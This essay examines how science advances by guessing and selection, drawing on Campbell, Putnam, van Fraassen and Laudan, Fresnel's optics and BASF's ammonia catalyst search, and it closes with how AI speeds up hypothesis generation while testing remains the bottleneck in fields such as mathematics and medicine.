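
The philosopher Karl Popper thought that science advances through conjectures and refutations. Scientists propose a bold theory, try to show it is wrong, and keep it only as long as it survives. A theory therefore has to be falsifiable, which the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web describes as being able to undergo selection.

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell extended this idea to every kind of learning, arguing that all new knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention, which means producing variants without foresight and keeping the ones that work. He reasoned that people who go beyond existing knowledge can't know what they will find, so they have to try things blindly. According to *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021), his claim was controversial for half a century, with philosophers and psychologists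 on both sides.

In *Universal Selection Theory*, Cziko mostly agrees with Campbell but thinks he goes too far. For example, a locksmith can put a blank key into a lock and use the marks left on it to cut a key that fits, without having to try a set of keys and reject the bad ones. But a thief guessing a four-digit code learns nothing from a wrong guess except not to repeat it, and may need 10,000 attempts. Most experiments fall between these extremes, because a failure usually gives some hint about what to try next.

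Much of the argument depends on what "blind" means. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings:

- Random guesses are all equally likely.
- Undirected guesses may differ in likelihood, but never because one of them would be more useful.
- Unjustified guesses are ones that nobody knows to be right in advance.

Biologists call mutations blind because they are undirected. Some are more common than others, but not because the organism needs them. Scientific guesses aren't blind in this sense. When the chemist August Kekulé proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring, he couldn't be sure he was right, so his guess was unjustified. But his knowledge of chemistry made a useful guess more likely, and he used the same knowledge to judge the result.

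Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, remark that if scientists guessed at random, it would be a miracle that astronomers have ideas about asteroids rather than something unrelated to astronomy. They still defend Campbell, arguing that rules of thumb guide scientists' guesses, but that people mostly found those rules through earlier blind guesses. They compare this to the evolution of wings. Half a wing is no use for flying, but it may have helped an animal trap insects, and later mutations could build on it.

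The rules of thumb may well have arisen this way. But a chemist who already has them is using a model and needs far fewer trials than one who doesn't. Kronfeldner points out that the two sides largely agree about how scientists think and disagree mainly about whether to call it Darwinian.

### Would success be a miracle?

Good guesses don't explain why surviving theories work so well. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam defended realism, roughly the view that our best theories are approximately true, as "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

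Bas van Fraassen replied in 1980 that selection explains science's success. A mouse needn't understand that a cat is its enemy to run from it, since animals that didn't run from their enemies died out. In the same way, theories compete fiercely, and only the successful ones remain because scientists abandon those that fail.

Selection can create an illusion of insight. Stein and Lipton borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a con man who sends free predictions to 1,024 gamblers. Each week, he tells half of them that a team will win and the other half that it will lose, then keeps writing only to those who got the correct prediction. After ten weeks, one gambler has received ten correct predictions in a row and may be willing to pay for the next, even though it is no better than a coin toss.

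If scientific theories had survived only by luck, they too would do no better than chance on new tests. The best theories do far better, so selection can't be the whole explanation of their success. Peter Lipton compared van Fraassen's answer to a club's rule of admitting only people with red hair, which explains why all the members have red hair but not why any particular member does.

Van Fraassen described the surviving theories as ones that had latched on to actual regularities in nature, rather than as lucky ones. A theory that has done this predicts well, so it is an accurate model in the sense used here. But he denied that its success shows it to be right about the hidden causes of those regularities.

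Magnus and Callender's *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* discusses the charge that Putnam's argument ignores how rare true theories may be to begin with. Suppose that ten of 1,000 candidate theories are roughly true and all ten pass a test, but 5% of the 990 false ones also pass by luck. About 50 false theories pass, so only about one in six of the successful theories is true. If the test were stricter, so that only one false theory in 1,000 passed but all the true ones still did, about 91% of the successful theories would be true.

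The same charge applies to the opposite argument, that today's theories are probably false because so many successful theories of the past were. Magnus and Callender think this is why neither side can win. A realist could drop the probabilities and say that truth is the best explanation of success. But *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* concludes that this would persuade fewer people and make it harder to answer the argument from past failures.

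Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, collected those past failures. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and physicists explained heat as a fluid. Both theories worked for a time, though neither substance exists. Laudan also found theories about real things that did badly. Alfred Wegener was right that continents move, but his theory was strikingly unsuccessful for about thirty years, until geologists modified it.

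Laudan's standard of success is rather low. He counts a theory as successful if it explained a wide range of things and some of its predictions came true. His list includes the humoral theory of medicine, which blamed illness on an imbalance of bodily fluids, but it is hard to name a disease that doctors could reliably cure by using it. The theories on his list that did work are a more serious problem for Putnam, and the best example comes from the study of light.

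### A bright spot in a shadow

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a competition at the Academy of Sciences in Paris with a theory that light is a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. All points on the disc's edge are equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves that pass the edge arrive there in step and reinforce each other. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

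This supports Putnam, because Fresnel hadn't designed his theory to fit the spot and few false theories would have predicted it. Van Fraassen's explanation works less well, since nobody had selected the theory for its success with such shadows. He could reply that people still tell the story only because the prediction came true. To assess that reply, we would need to know how many equally surprising predictions of the period failed.

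But Fresnel was wrong about what light is. He thought the waves travelled through the ether, an invisible substance that filled all space, and physicists gave up the ether in the early twentieth century. Laudan points out that ether theories were far more successful in their day than theories about atoms, even though atoms exist.

In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall replied that later physicists had kept the mathematical structure of Fresnel's theory. For example, Fresnel calculated how much light a sheet of glass reflects. Let i be the angle at which a ray arrives, measured from the perpendicular, and r the angle at which it continues inside the glass. For light that vibrates in the same plane as the arriving and reflected rays,

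share reflected = [tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)]².

With ordinary glass, a ray that arrives at 45° continues at about 28°, and the surface reflects 0.8% of this kind of light. At about 56°, the two angles add up to 90°, the tangent in the denominator becomes infinite, and the surface reflects none of it. Photographers rely on this when they use a polarising filter to see through a shop window. Fresnel derived the formula by treating light as a vibration of the ether. Physicists still use the formula, but they now derive it from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields.

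The case is unusually favourable to Worrall because these equations survived unchanged, whereas Newton's laws of motion survive only as an approximation for speeds well below that of light. Identifying which part of a theory was its structure is also much easier once its successor is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* treats it as an open question whether some parts of theories are more likely to survive than others.

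The false part of Fresnel's theory, the ether, led physicists to a wrong prediction when they applied it to a new question. If the Earth moves through the ether, light should take slightly longer to make a round trip in some directions than in others. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference with an instrument that turns it into a shift in a pattern of light and dark bands. They expected a shift of 0.4 of the distance between two bands and found less than a twentieth of that. A planner could therefore have relied on the theory to design a lens, since it was very accurate about shadows and reflections, but not to measure the Earth's speed.

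Laudan allows that an approximately true theory would be demonstrably successful if "approximately true" meant only that its observable predictions were close to the facts. He says realists can't use this definition because they also want theories to be right about hidden causes. This report defines an accurate model in nearly the same way, and optimisation needs nothing more. The philosophers' dispute is therefore mostly about whether theories are right about hidden causes, which the LessWrong dispute doesn't depend on.

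### Thousands of tests for one catalyst

In the early twentieth century, chemists wanted to make ammonia, which farmers needed for fertiliser, from nitrogen and hydrogen. The reaction was extremely slow, and it could stop when the gas contained hardly any ammonia. A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, but it can't change how far the reaction can go. The laws of thermodynamics, the theory of heat and energy, set that limit.

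One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen make two molecules of ammonia. Four molecules become two, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction also gives off heat, so low temperatures favour it. If the gases start in the right proportions, x is the share of ammonia when the reaction stops, and P is the pressure in atmospheres, then approximately

x / (1 − x)² = c × P.

The number c depends only on temperature. The chemist Fritz Haber's measurements give it a value of about 0.0013 at 500 °C. The table shows the largest possible share of ammonia under different conditions.

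| Temperature | Ordinary pressure | 200 atmospheres |
|---|---|---|
| 400 °C | 0.44% | 36% |
| 500 °C | 0.13% | 18% |
| 600 °C | 0.05% | 8% |

No catalyst can exceed these figures. A company could have tested every substance on Earth at 500 °C and ordinary pressure without getting more than 0.13% ammonia. The theory also helped to correct the measurements it was based on. Haber had first reported about 0.012% ammonia at 1,000 °C and ordinary pressure. Walther Nernst used a new theorem about heat to calculate that the true figure must be much lower, and when Haber and Robert Le Rossignol measured it again in 1907, they found about 0.005%.

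But nobody could work out from thermodynamics which substance would make the reaction fast enough. In 1909 Haber succeeded with osmium, a metal so rare that the world's stock was about 100 kilograms. The German chemical company BASF, which had taken up the process, asked Alwin Mittasch to find a replacement. His team built small reactors that needed only about two grams of catalyst each. By early 1912 they had run some 6,500 tests on about 2,500 substances.

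Earlier findings guided even these tests. Mittasch suspected from earlier work on nitrogen compounds that mixtures would do better than pure metals. Late in 1909 a sample of Swedish iron ore worked surprisingly well, although pure iron had done poorly. The team guessed that impurities in the ore were responsible, so they added small amounts of other substances to pure iron to find out which ones helped. This led them to iron with a little aluminium oxide and potassium oxide, and manufacturers still use very similar catalysts. There are 34,220 ways to choose three elements out of 60, even before varying the amounts, so 2,500 substances would have been a small sample without such clues.

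When BASF opened its first ammonia plant in 1913, nobody knew in detail why the iron catalyst worked. Gerhard Ertl and others did not work out step by step how nitrogen molecules split apart on the iron's surface until the 1970s and 1980s.

azsantosk's view of science fits the thermodynamic half of this story. In *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, science generates "harder elements" of a world model. An agent can learn that if a search relies only on these, the rewards it predicts are real. The equilibrium law is one of these elements, because Haber could use it to work out which conditions were worth trying before anyone had built a factory to run at 200 atmospheres. The objector's view fits the other half, since the team had to find the catalyst by making samples and testing them. Chemists had also needed contact with the world to establish the equilibrium law, but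 they didn't have to establish it again for each new substance.

The law saved Mittasch's team a great many tests. If they had known nothing about equilibrium and had tried each of their 2,500 substances at ten temperatures and ten pressures, they would have needed 250,000 tests, which would have taken about a century at the rate they were working.

### Predicting before testing

Mittasch had a reason for most of what he tried, but some people think it is safer to experiment without a theory. Yudkowsky calls this blind empiricism. In one of his examples, a start-up founder showed users an early version of a product and was disheartened when they didn't want it. Yudkowsky thought the founder could have predicted this, because the early version wasn't the best available tool for anything the users were trying to do. The founder therefore learned almost nothing from the test about whether they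 would want a better version.

Information theory supports part of this argument. If someone is 95% sure that a test will fail, the result gives them 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit if they consider success and failure equally likely. Writing down a prediction first shows them which experiments they can learn from, and makes it harder to claim afterwards that their theory had implied the result.

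Bits don't measure what a result is worth, though. Mittasch could expect nearly every sample to fail, but a single success was worth all the tests. Predicting also takes effort, which may not be worthwhile when tests are quick. In Smith's genetics experiment, most of the AI agents that had to predict each score did no better than repeated independent attempts.

Yudkowsky's own evidence is a few conversations, and he warns that his account of them is biased. He also accepts that people who can't give up a refuted theory might be better off just collecting observations. For familiar tasks, he recommends relying on past results. In one study he describes, students expected to finish an assignment ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

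His better argument is that someone who has only a record of results can judge a new case by how much it resembles the old ones, but may not know which resemblances matter. A chemist who had only seen catalysts tested at ordinary pressure would have had good reason to think that ammonia synthesis was hopeless. The equilibrium law shows that raising the pressure increases the yield of ammonia.

### Exact checkers and slow trials

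AI now helps scientists produce hypotheses much faster, but the time it takes to test one differs enormously between fields. Mathematics is the most favourable case. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof came as 17 million lines of computer-checked Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

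The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. If it is true, the non-trivial zeros of a certain function, an infinite set of points, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had already checked more than ten trillion of these points by computer without finding an exception. This was good evidence, but no number of checks could have settled the infinitely many remaining cases.

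A strong search in mathematics also avoids the usual danger of an inaccurate model. Lean rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, so a search can't succeed with a proof that merely looks convincing. People only have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove. AlphaEvolve's programs are nearly as easy to check, because a computer can run and score them. Evolved enzymes take longer to check, because chemists have to make them first.

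Medicine is at the other extreme, since nobody has exact rules for how a human body will respond to a new drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company reports that the first patient received it on 9 September 2026 in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. According to the same announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Faster discovery can shorten only part of this process. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, using AI to make the design ten times faster reduces the total only from ten years to 8.2.

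Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

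A longer backlog doesn't show whether the extra hypotheses are good. If they are worse than the old ones, scientists will waste more of their tests. But a more accurate model can relieve the bottleneck by helping scientists choose what to test, as it can for companies with more product ideas than they can try. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, so better predictions could spare drug companies many long trials.
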